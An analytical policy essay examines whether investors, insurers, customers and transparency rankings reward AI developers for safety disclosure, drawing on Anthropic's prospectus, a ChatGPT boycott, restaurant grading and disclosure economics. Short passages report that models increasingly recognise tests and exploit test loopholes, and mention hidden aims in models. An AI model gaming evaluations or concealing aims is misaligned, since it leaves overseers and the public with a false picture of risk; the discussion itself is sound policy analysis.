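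Chakravorti compiled a register of AI harms and wants companies to address the kinds it lists, but his limited criticism is fair. A prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, so Anthropic can tell investors everything they need to know and still say little about who else might be harmed.

Mowshowitz is more critical of the prospectus, even as a document for investors. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes that its main business plan is to use its models to build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic's profits depend on the practice that worries many safety researchers most, and an investor who reads the prospectus carefully may push the company to do more of it.

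### Candour or legal cover?

In CNA's *As SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic plan blockbuster IPOs*, written before any of the three had listed, Khomyn expected the listings to make AI companies more open, because shareholders can sue a listed company for misleading them about a risk. Bank of America paid $2.43 billion to settle a lawsuit over its purchase of Merrill Lynch, and Countrywide Financial paid $600 million to settle another over the risks of its subprime mortgages.

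If Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of a powerful model and North Korean hackers used it to break into US government systems, Anthropic's share price would probably fall. Shareholders could also sue the company for not disclosing the risk. The fear of such a lawsuit gives the company's lawyers a reason to disclose more in advance.

Khomyn's account of the law is a little broad. Under the rule she cites, Rule 10b-5, shareholders must show that the company misled them, and the US Supreme Court decided in 2024 that silence alone is not enough. The law on prospectuses is stricter. A company can be liable for leaving out an important fact that it had to include, even by mistake. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore strongest when a company first sells shares. As Khomyn acknowledges, this threat protects the public only indirectly, and only from harms that eventually lower the share price.

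The less flattering explanation is that the warnings protect Anthropic, since shareholders can hardly complain about a danger the company described before they bought shares. Lawyers have good reason to list every risk, because adding one costs almost nothing and omitting one could cost billions. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

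Both explanations are probably right. The threat of lawsuits makes companies mention more risks but gives them little reason to say how likely each one is. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people might bypass its safeguards or that staff might accidentally disable them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That warning would be true whether such failures happened every week or never. Anthropic's risk report is more useful because it disclosed an actual lapse, in which contractors' conversations went eleven months without biological-weapon classifiers.

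The law may even discourage that kind of detail. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company worried about this might keep its long list of possible dangers but publish fewer details about what has gone wrong. Legal protection for honest reports would reduce the problem, as it does for pilots, although shareholders would find it harder to sue a company that had misled them.

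### What can Anthropic's share price tell us?

After weeks of headlines about human extinction, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had expected. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but set the price at $83 on November 18, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The National reports that an analyst at the research firm PitchBook said investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

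The warnings did not stop the sale, but investors may still have taken them into account. If they saw a 10% chance of losing everything, they would have paid about $83 for a share they otherwise considered worth $92. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the danger.

The price has moved a great deal since then.

| Date (2026) | Share price | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83, set by Anthropic | Demand far exceeded the shares on offer |
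| November 19 | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| November 24 | Low of about $76 | No clear cause |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close | Anthropic delayed its next model, and an index added the shares |
| December 3 | $121.04 at the close | Nasdaq 100 entry announced after trading ended |

The rise in Anthropic's share price on November 30 looks at first like a reward for safety. It followed Dario Amodei's announcement that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and had gained about 16% by the end of the day, according to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).

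Shareholders might have welcomed the delay because it made an accident or strict regulation less likely. But the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Funds usually make such purchases near the close, so this buying is a weaker explanation for the rise at the opening, although other traders could have bought early in anticipation.

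Nolan also reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours and some experts doubted them, but rumours of a more powerful model could also attract buyers. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay would cost the company little. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said in September that slower releases would not undermine OpenAI's revenue growth, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

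A single day's price change is weak evidence of how investors respond to safety disclosure. Anthropic's shares fell by about 12% on November 24, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) could not identify a clear cause. If unrelated news typically moves the price by 10% a day and a safety announcement moves it by 1%, a researcher would need about 400 announcements before the average effect was twice its standard error.

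Researchers can remove some of this noise by subtracting the movement of similar shares or by studying many companies at once, as Hamilton did. The second method is difficult with frontier developers because there are few of them, and some belong to companies such as Google that earn most of their money from other products.

Index funds make the price even harder to interpret, because they will have to buy the shares whatever Anthropic discloses about safety. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq 100 on December 21, and JPMorgan expects this to create demand for more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares, according to another German article, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

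### Why are insurers excluding AI risks?

Insurers ought to be better than shareholders at rewarding safety, because they must price each customer's risk. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs it $10 billion, an insurer needs an annual premium of at least $200 million to cover the expected claims. A developer that can prove its chance is 1% should save $100 million a year. Tomei and colleagues report that higher premiums have led owners of commercial buildings to install new roofs, and that insurers charge companies with better defences less for cover against cyberattacks.

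An insurer may also care about harm that its customer ignores. LawAI, a legal research group, gives the example of an insurer that covers most of the houses in a neighbourhood. When one owner makes a house fire-resistant, the insurer also saves money on the neighbours' houses, so it has more reason than the owner to encourage the work. Similarly, an insurer that covered both a developer and thousands of businesses the developer's model might harm would gain a lot if the model were safer.

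But many insurers are refusing to cover harm from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a press report that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from companies' policies. These exclusions do not reward companies for being careful. They also remove the advantage in LawAI's example, because an insurer that does not pay for AI damage has no reason to prevent it.

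One reason for insurers to be cautious is that a single failure could produce many claims at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, expects ten claims and will rarely see more than twenty if the accidents are unrelated. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, one fault could make them all claim in the same year. The average number of claims might be no higher, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe.

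Insurers could learn to price everyday AI failures, such as bad medical advice, as they did with cyber risks. They lost a lot of money on cyber insurance in the 2010s because they had little experience with it, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and collected better data, as Semafor reported in October 2025.

Insurers have no past claims from AI catastrophes to learn from, so they would have to rely on developers' own tests and incident reports, or on outside experts who examine the models. But Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re points out that when Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a limited group because of its hacking ability, it also kept the model from many of the experts insurers rely on to evaluate such risks.

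## Can users and business customers choose an AI provider by its safety?

A customer can reward a careful AI developer by choosing its product over a rival's. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, so even a slight preference for safety could shift a lot of revenue between developers. But a published test result affects sales only if customers see it, understand it, care about it and can switch. Losing those customers improves safety only if the developer then notices why they left and acts on it.

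### From a safety document to a lost customer

Suppose a third of users open a developer's safety documents, half of those understand them, half of those who do would give up some convenience for a safer product, and half of those can easily switch. Only one user in 24, or about 4%, would then switch after a bad safety result. If the developer earns $20 billion a year from users, losing that share would cost it about $830 million a year, enough to justify an expensive safeguard. But if only one user in a hundred opens the documents, the loss falls to $25 million.

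*Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a guide for managers that Google helped to fund, reports a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers. Only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card, a document much like a system card, and presumably far fewer had compared two cards before choosing an assistant.

Safety information is also hard to understand. Users of hospital report cards often struggle with death rates, so Sander, Emmert and colleagues (2015), in *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards*, examined how ten German report cards presented them for a heart procedure. A death rate is much simpler than a system card's account of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

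Switching is easier, at least for individuals. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* says that trying another assistant takes almost no effort. Leaving one altogether may be harder. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) notes that Gemini is closely tied to Google's other products, and someone who uses Claude for programming may not find an equally good replacement.

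Even if some users leave, the developer may not know why. If 5% of subscribers cancel in a typical month and that figure often moves by half a percentage point, nobody will notice an extra 0.1 points caused by a bad test result. A scandal that makes thousands of people cancel on the same day is much easier to notice.

### Whose safety will users pay for?

Suppose better security cuts a user's yearly chance of a data leak from 2% to 1%, and a leak would cost that user $500. The improvement is worth $5 a year to each user, or $500 million to 100 million users. Suppose also that a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage by a tenth of a percentage point. That is worth $1 billion a year to the world, or about 12 cents to each of eight billion people. The safeguard does twice as much good as the better security, but a selfish user would pay 40 times as much for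 the security.

In Smith and Luka's survey, 73% of respondents chose accuracy and 49% chose privacy and data protection when asked what they most needed from transparency. End users cared most about sources for an assistant's answers, information about privacy, and signs of how confident the assistant was. Developers and policymakers cared more about independent audits and effects on society.

Surveys of what people say they want are weak evidence of what they will pay for. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) gives better evidence by studying how 1,999 American users valued different ways of handling their data, but this is still protection for the user rather than for other people. A fuller experiment would offer people the same assistant at different prices, with a label promising either to protect their data or to protect strangers from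 attacks.

Some customers want to use AI to do harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a government could use to suppress political speech. Such a customer won't pay extra for software that prevents this. Microsoft sells facial recognition and has called for rules requiring every company to build in protections.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success of disclosure to customers is restaurant hygiene grading. Inspectors had visited Los Angeles restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the grades. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their grades in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

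*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, compared inspection scores, sales and hospital admissions before and after the grade cards were introduced. It found that the cards raised scores by about 5%. Sales had not depended on hygiene scores before, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

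Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display the card. Scores there improved almost as much as in cities where display was compulsory, which is what the theory of unraveling predicts. But Jin and Leslie acknowledge that these restaurants may have expected the cards to become compulsory soon.

The study was influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 places that have adopted restaurant grading since. In 61% of the adoption debates they found, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

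In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie attributed the difference to the restaurant grade cards, but the fall in Los Angeles probably had another cause. Their inference is valid only if illness would have followed the same trend in both places without the cards. Southern California, however, was recovering from one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which Northern California had largely escaped. The outbreak was apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch.

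Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, cases fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also repeated Jin and Leslie's calculation for the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grade cards that year. They found an apparent benefit about as large as that of the real cards in Los Angeles.

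Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, confirmed that illness fell much more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but cases in Orange County had been falling for two years before the rule, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

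Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and sales. However, Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to rule out more generous inspectors as the explanation for higher scores. Without that fall, the higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The finding that diners respond to a grade in the window is better supported.

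Diners also seem to respond to hygiene scores online. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco with Yelp, a restaurant review website. When Yelp displayed the city's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A plain warning about poor hygiene reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another. These figures measure intentions, not sales, but they suggest that an AI developer's customers would be more likely to notice a short warning where they download an app than a long risk report on the company's website.

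### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

A simple rating can also encourage providers to improve the rating instead of the service. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed.

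Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, who each have a 1% chance of dying, and 20 very sick ones, who each have an 8% chance. On average, 2.4 of the 100 patients die. If the surgeon turns the sick patients away, the published death rate falls from 2.4% to 1%. But if 12% of the sick patients die without surgery, the average number of deaths among all 100 rises to 3.2.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found evidence that this happened. They compared records of older Americans in the two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They looked at everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, as well as those who had bypass surgery. Hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients arrive, because a heart attack is an emergency.

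After the reports began, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4% to 5% less ill than before, judging by their hospital use in the previous year, but heart attack patients had not become healthier. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the reports.

The reports made sicker heart attack patients more likely to end up at teaching hospitals, which probably offered better care. But among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more operations and gained little. Hospital spending rose by about 4%.

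Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end about two years after Pennsylvania's first report, so the study could have missed slower improvements in surgery. Several studies of New York had found large improvements, but those included only patients who had the operation, and their death rate would fall even if surgeons only refused risky cases.

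If a safety label counted wrong medical answers, an AI developer could improve its score by making its assistant refuse hard questions. People with unusual symptoms would then get less help. OpenAI's tests of Claude showed the same trade-off between wrong answers and refusals. A label could count refusals as well as errors, but it would then be harder to read, and developers would look for something else that it left out.

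The surgeons changed their behaviour even though most patients probably never looked at the figures. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of heart surgery in England, says that patients generally do not use published performance data when choosing care. *The effect of public reporting of acute myocardial infarction* surveyed 494 people about South Korea's hospital ratings and found that 61% knew little or nothing about them. If they had a heart attack, 63% would choose a nearby hospital and 10% a highly rated one. Choosing a nearby hospital is sensible in an emergency, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would choose an AI assistant when they have time to compare. But a provider that fears bad publicity may react to a rating long before its customers do.

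### Can business customers choose for everyone else?

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, expects doctors to help patients interpret published results. A company's procurement staff, who choose and negotiate with its suppliers, can likewise help employees who use AI at work interpret developers' risk reports. A hospital with 5,000 employees needs only one of them to read a developer's report. That person can also send the developer a questionnaire, refuse to sign a contract until it answers, and write the answers into the contract.

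Suppose ten hospitals each pay a developer $2 million a year and will leave unless it runs a $5 million test of its model's medical advice. The developer would lose $20 million in sales, so it will probably run the test. Patients benefit without reading any safety reports, and if the developer improves its ordinary model as a result, so do people who use it at home. But if only two hospitals insist, the developer would rather lose their $4 million than pay for the test. Each hospital may also hope that the others will insist so that it doesn't have to.

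Smith and Luka write that procurement teams check suppliers' documentation as part of formal risk assessments, and that being able to verify a supplier's AI practices can decide who wins the contract. This is plausible, but they do not test it against actual purchases. An experiment could show procurement staff pairs of bids that differ only in safety report and price, and measure how much cheaper the bid with the worse report must be to win.

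Business customers can also protect themselves without choosing a safer product. Tomei and colleagues report that, to keep up their sales, some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. An indemnity gives the supplier a reason to prevent the failures it would have to pay for, even if the customer reads none of its safety documents. But the customer then has less reason to read them, and is protected only up to the amount the supplier can pay.

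A large customer can also press a provider to loosen its safety limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon already understood Anthropic's restrictions and objected to them, so better disclosure would not have saved the contract.

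### Why did people leave ChatGPT in February 2026?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on Friday, February 27, within hours of the breakdown with Anthropic. Many people were angry, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged them to leave ChatGPT. The app-tracking company Sensor Tower (2026) recorded a sharp rise in uninstalls. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* and Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI* give Sensor Tower's download figures.

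| What Sensor Tower measured in the US | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, February 28 | up 295% on the day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average, February 28 to March 3 | up 200% on the previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT downloads, February 28 and March 1 | down 13%, then another 5% |
| Claude downloads, February 27 and 28 | up 37%, then 51% |

These percentages do not show how many people left. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that this count included people who had only pledged to quit or shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had been weekly users and left for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its users.

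News coverage of the dispute seems to have set off the boycott, and there is no sign that system cards or safety frameworks had much to do with it. But the contract excerpt that OpenAI published did matter. It allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's AI for "all lawful purposes", and critics feared that this could include mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and had more safeguards than any earlier deal for classified use. Many people did not believe OpenAI, and customers who distrust a developer may treat its published promises as worthless.

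According to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*, the boycotters also objected on their website to political donations by OpenAI's leaders, the company's spending against state AI laws, and the alleged use of its technology by the US immigration agency. We can't tell from the uninstalls how many people left over safety and how many over politics. Most of these complaints concern harm to other people, so the boycott suggests that some users care about more than their own safety, at least when switching is very easy.

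OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and said the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He planned to amend the contract to say that the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. Some OpenAI employees had also criticised the deal, so users may deserve only part of the credit for his response.

How long the effect lasted is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults three times in March and April 2026. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in the first survey, 4.4% in the second and 4.3% in the third. Claude was the only AI service in the survey with a statistically significant rise, and that rise was barely significant. The surveys began after the boycott did, so they can't show how much Claude gained in the first few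 days. They suggest it kept growing for several weeks, but people may also have joined because they liked the product.

Some of Claude's new users probably kept ChatGPT. The University of Maryland's business school notes that overall use of AI assistants grew during the boycott. ChatGPT had already been losing ground because of advertisements and stronger competitors, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In June, 58% of the American users in Zou's survey still used ChatGPT as their main assistant, compared with 25% for Gemini.

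The hacking incidents of that summer would be a better test of whether customers punish safety failures, because the public learned about each developer's incidents on a different date. Researchers could compare the change in each company's usage after its own news with the change in its rivals' usage over the same days. The comparison might also show whether customers are more forgiving of a company that volunteers the information, as Anthropic did, than of one that discloses it only when asked, as Google did.

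## Is what developers publish true, complete and comparable?

A rival's engineers can learn from any accurate document, but investors and customers also need results that are roughly comparable across developers. Several research groups have graded what AI companies publish. The grades are mostly poor, but they measure different things and are easy to misread.

### What do the grades measure?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. Seven companies sent in a report, and the researchers searched for the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic.

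In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight promises that AI companies first made to the US government in 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding faults, and answered them using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

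In a third exercise, the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The broadest of the four gradings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents, press reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

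| Grading | What it measures | Highest | Lowest | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Amount disclosed | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mean of about 41 |
| Wang and colleagues | Published proof of keeping promises | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% | Mean of 52% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments written in frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | Median of 18% |
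| Future of Life Institute | Experts' opinion of safety practices | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F | Median of D− |

OpenAI did better than any other company on the White House promises, but in 2025 it came second to last among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions of the transparency index. Both results can be right, because the promises cover matters such as safety research and bug bounties, while much of the index concerns training data, computing power and energy use.

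A high transparency score therefore doesn't mean that a company's model is safe. IBM scored 95 because it tells the public a great deal about its model, and the same disclosures would get the same score if the model were dangerous. A careful company that kept its methods secret would score badly.

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading safety itself, since it counts how models behave in standard tests and how companies respond to accidents. But it also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. Many people support that call, but a hospital choosing a chatbot learns little from a company's refusal to sign it.

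### What do developers leave out?

Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use, and what people do with their models after release. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Such overlap affects safety results as well as mathematics scores. A model that has seen a safety test's questions in training may refuse them but still answer similar ones from a real attacker.

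The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the questions and added new companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the idea that corporate customers demand more information than individuals do, although the companies may differ in other ways. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

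Companies also publish little evidence that they protect model weights from theft, as they promised to do. They scored 17% on average on this promise in Wang and colleagues' study, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, so it does not show that a company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and a detailed description would help a thief. But an investor who reads only public documents cannot tell which companies protect their weights well.

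Some dangers are missing from the documents because developers have not found them. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often recognise that they are being tested, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A developer could therefore publish all its results and still give customers a false picture.

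### Can anyone check what they publish?

Outsiders mostly have to take developers at their word. The Future of Life Institute says it could not verify individual companies' claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. It also had difficulty distinguishing companies with poor practices from those that merely disclose little. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that developers themselves, or evaluators they have hired, are largely responsible for verifying safety.

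The institute's reviewers found that almost no company has its safety tests independently reviewed. They also worried that companies offer money to some of the outside testers who assess them, including those working for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, though payment does not make a tester dishonest, and listed companies also pay their own auditors.

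Many promises are too vague for anyone to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The possibility of a fine makes a framework more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

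Companies could improve their frameworks without any new ideas. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other 11 companies would score 54%, three times the median. Typical practice falls furthest short of best practice in governance, such as who makes the final decision and who can challenge it. Other industries solved much of the governance problem long ago. But these scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company with a vague framework may be careful in practice.

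Companies can also change clear promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused its coverage of the index on this retreat. Companies may have good reasons to revise a framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a retreat without a list of the changes and the reasons for them. For investors, a framework is therefore much better evidence of what a company intends now than of what it will do over the next few years.

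### Why is it hard to compare two developers?

Both developers and their critics regard the automation of AI research as a serious danger. In June 2026, a customer could not have used Anthropic's and xAI's documents to compare how capable their leading models were of it. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic's tests of this ability, but xAI had published no data on it.

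Even when two developers both report a result, the results may not be comparable. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular kind of request 5% of the time. A developer that makes each request once will report a failure rate of about 5%. A developer that makes each request ten times, and counts a failure if any of the answers is dangerous, will report about 40% for the same model. Both figures are true, but a customer who compares them will prefer the developer that tested less thoroughly.

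Experts could correct for this if developers described their methods more fully. Wan and colleagues found that companies often describe their tests in too little detail for others to repeat them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks in the documents that developers publish with their models. The standard would help most if all the leading developers adopted it, because if only one company follows it, readers have no similar reports to compare with that company's.

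Safety frameworks differ in design as well as quality, so a threshold in one company's framework may have no counterpart in another's. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores to judge their models, unlike most developers. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophes.

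An overall grade hides these differences and can look more exact than it is. OpenAI scored 2.28 in the Future of Life Institute's index, where a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute gives it a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Assuming five reviewers graded each area, OpenAI would have reached a clear C+ if two of them had each raised one grade from C to C+. Mistral scored 0.33, and changes that small could not explain the gap between it and OpenAI. The index is therefore better at separating high scorers from low scorers than at ranking the high scorers.

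### How can companies shape the evidence about risk?

A company can influence what the public knows long before it publishes a document. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to describe four ways of doing so:

- **generation:** a company influences which studies people carry out, and how;
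- **visibility:** it controls who sees the results, both inside and outside the company;
- **credibility:** it affects how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it;
- **acknowledgment:** it avoids admitting that a risk exists, or admits only part of it.

Older industries have done all four. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that spent much of its money on questions other than whether smoking causes cancer, and the companies publicly cast doubt on studies that found it did. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2004 New York's attorney general accused the drug company GlaxoSmithKline of hiding trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty over US government claims that it had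 failed to report what it knew about the risks of a chemical used to make Teflon.

AI developers can leave the public without evidence about risks, whether or not they mean to. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials on the leading models it examined. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when an AI model helps them. They are slow and expensive, so a developer may have an innocent reason for skipping them, but without them nobody has the evidence. Information can also stay with one team inside a company. OpenAI's leaders, for example, did not know how significant one team's findings about its agents were. When Google did not disclose its model's break-ins, it decided for everyone else how much the risk mattered.

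A rule about publication covers only part of the problem, because a company can comply fully and still choose which tests to run. This does not make AI developers equivalent to tobacco companies, and some have published results that embarrassed them.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that could help, including protection for whistleblowers, less confidentiality for companies, and changes to liability. Another is to expand legal privilege, which lets people keep certain documents out of court. This could keep more information hidden, but an engineer may investigate a fault more honestly if a lawyer cannot later use the report against the company. Regulators therefore have to choose between obtaining more of the existing evidence and encouraging companies to produce more.

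### Does a duty to publish discourage testing?

A company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to investigate. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents an economic model of this objection. In the model, firms learn how risky their products are only if they pay for a test. As in Dye's argument, buyers cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has bad results or no results.

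Suppose each firm's product is equally likely to be safe or risky. A safe product is worth 90 to a buyer and a risky one 30, and each costs 50 to supply. Testing a product costs 12 for a third of firms and 40 for the rest.

First suppose the law requires firms to publish every test result. Buyers know a silent firm has not tested, so they pay the average value of 60, and the firm makes 10. If a firm tests and gets a good result, it sells for 90 and makes 40. If it gets a bad result, buyers will pay only 30, so the firm withdraws the product and makes nothing. Before paying for the test, it makes 20 on average, which is 10 more than it would make without testing. Since the cheapest test costs 12, no firm tests.

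Suppose that firms can hide bad results, and that those with cheap tests run them. For every silent firm with a bad result, four others have not tested. Buyers therefore pay silent firms an average of 54, which leaves each with 4.

| | Must publish results | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | 10 | 4 |
| Profit after a good result | 40 | 40 |
| Profit after a bad result | 0 | 4 |
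| Gain from testing, before its cost | 10 | 18 |

The test is now worth 18, so a third of firms run it. The difference arises partly because firms can hide a bad result, and partly because firms that don't test do worse, since buyers suspect them of hiding something.

More testing does not always help buyers. In this example, the firms that get bad results keep selling risky products for 54, which is more than the products are worth. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure works best when good results persuade people to buy something useful that they would otherwise avoid.

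Their model also leaves out one of the main reasons to test an AI model, which is to fix its faults. Suppose a firm can make a risky product safe for 25. After a bad result, it repairs the product, sells it for 90 and makes 15. A test then raises its average profit from 10 to 27.5, even if it must publish everything, so firms with cheap tests will run them. A duty to publish should therefore do little to discourage tests for faults that are cheap to repair. It is more likely to discourage tests for faults that developers do not know how to repair, which could easily include hidden aims in a model.

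The effect may be worse when the danger is to people other than the developer's customers. A test showing that a model doesn't help people build biological weapons probably won't let the developer charge more, while a bad result could bring lawsuits or a ban. The company then has little to gain from testing and a lot to lose, at least until an accident happens.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, making firms pay for all the harm they cause would remove the problem, because buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the test results. But no developer could pay for all the harm from the worst catastrophes.

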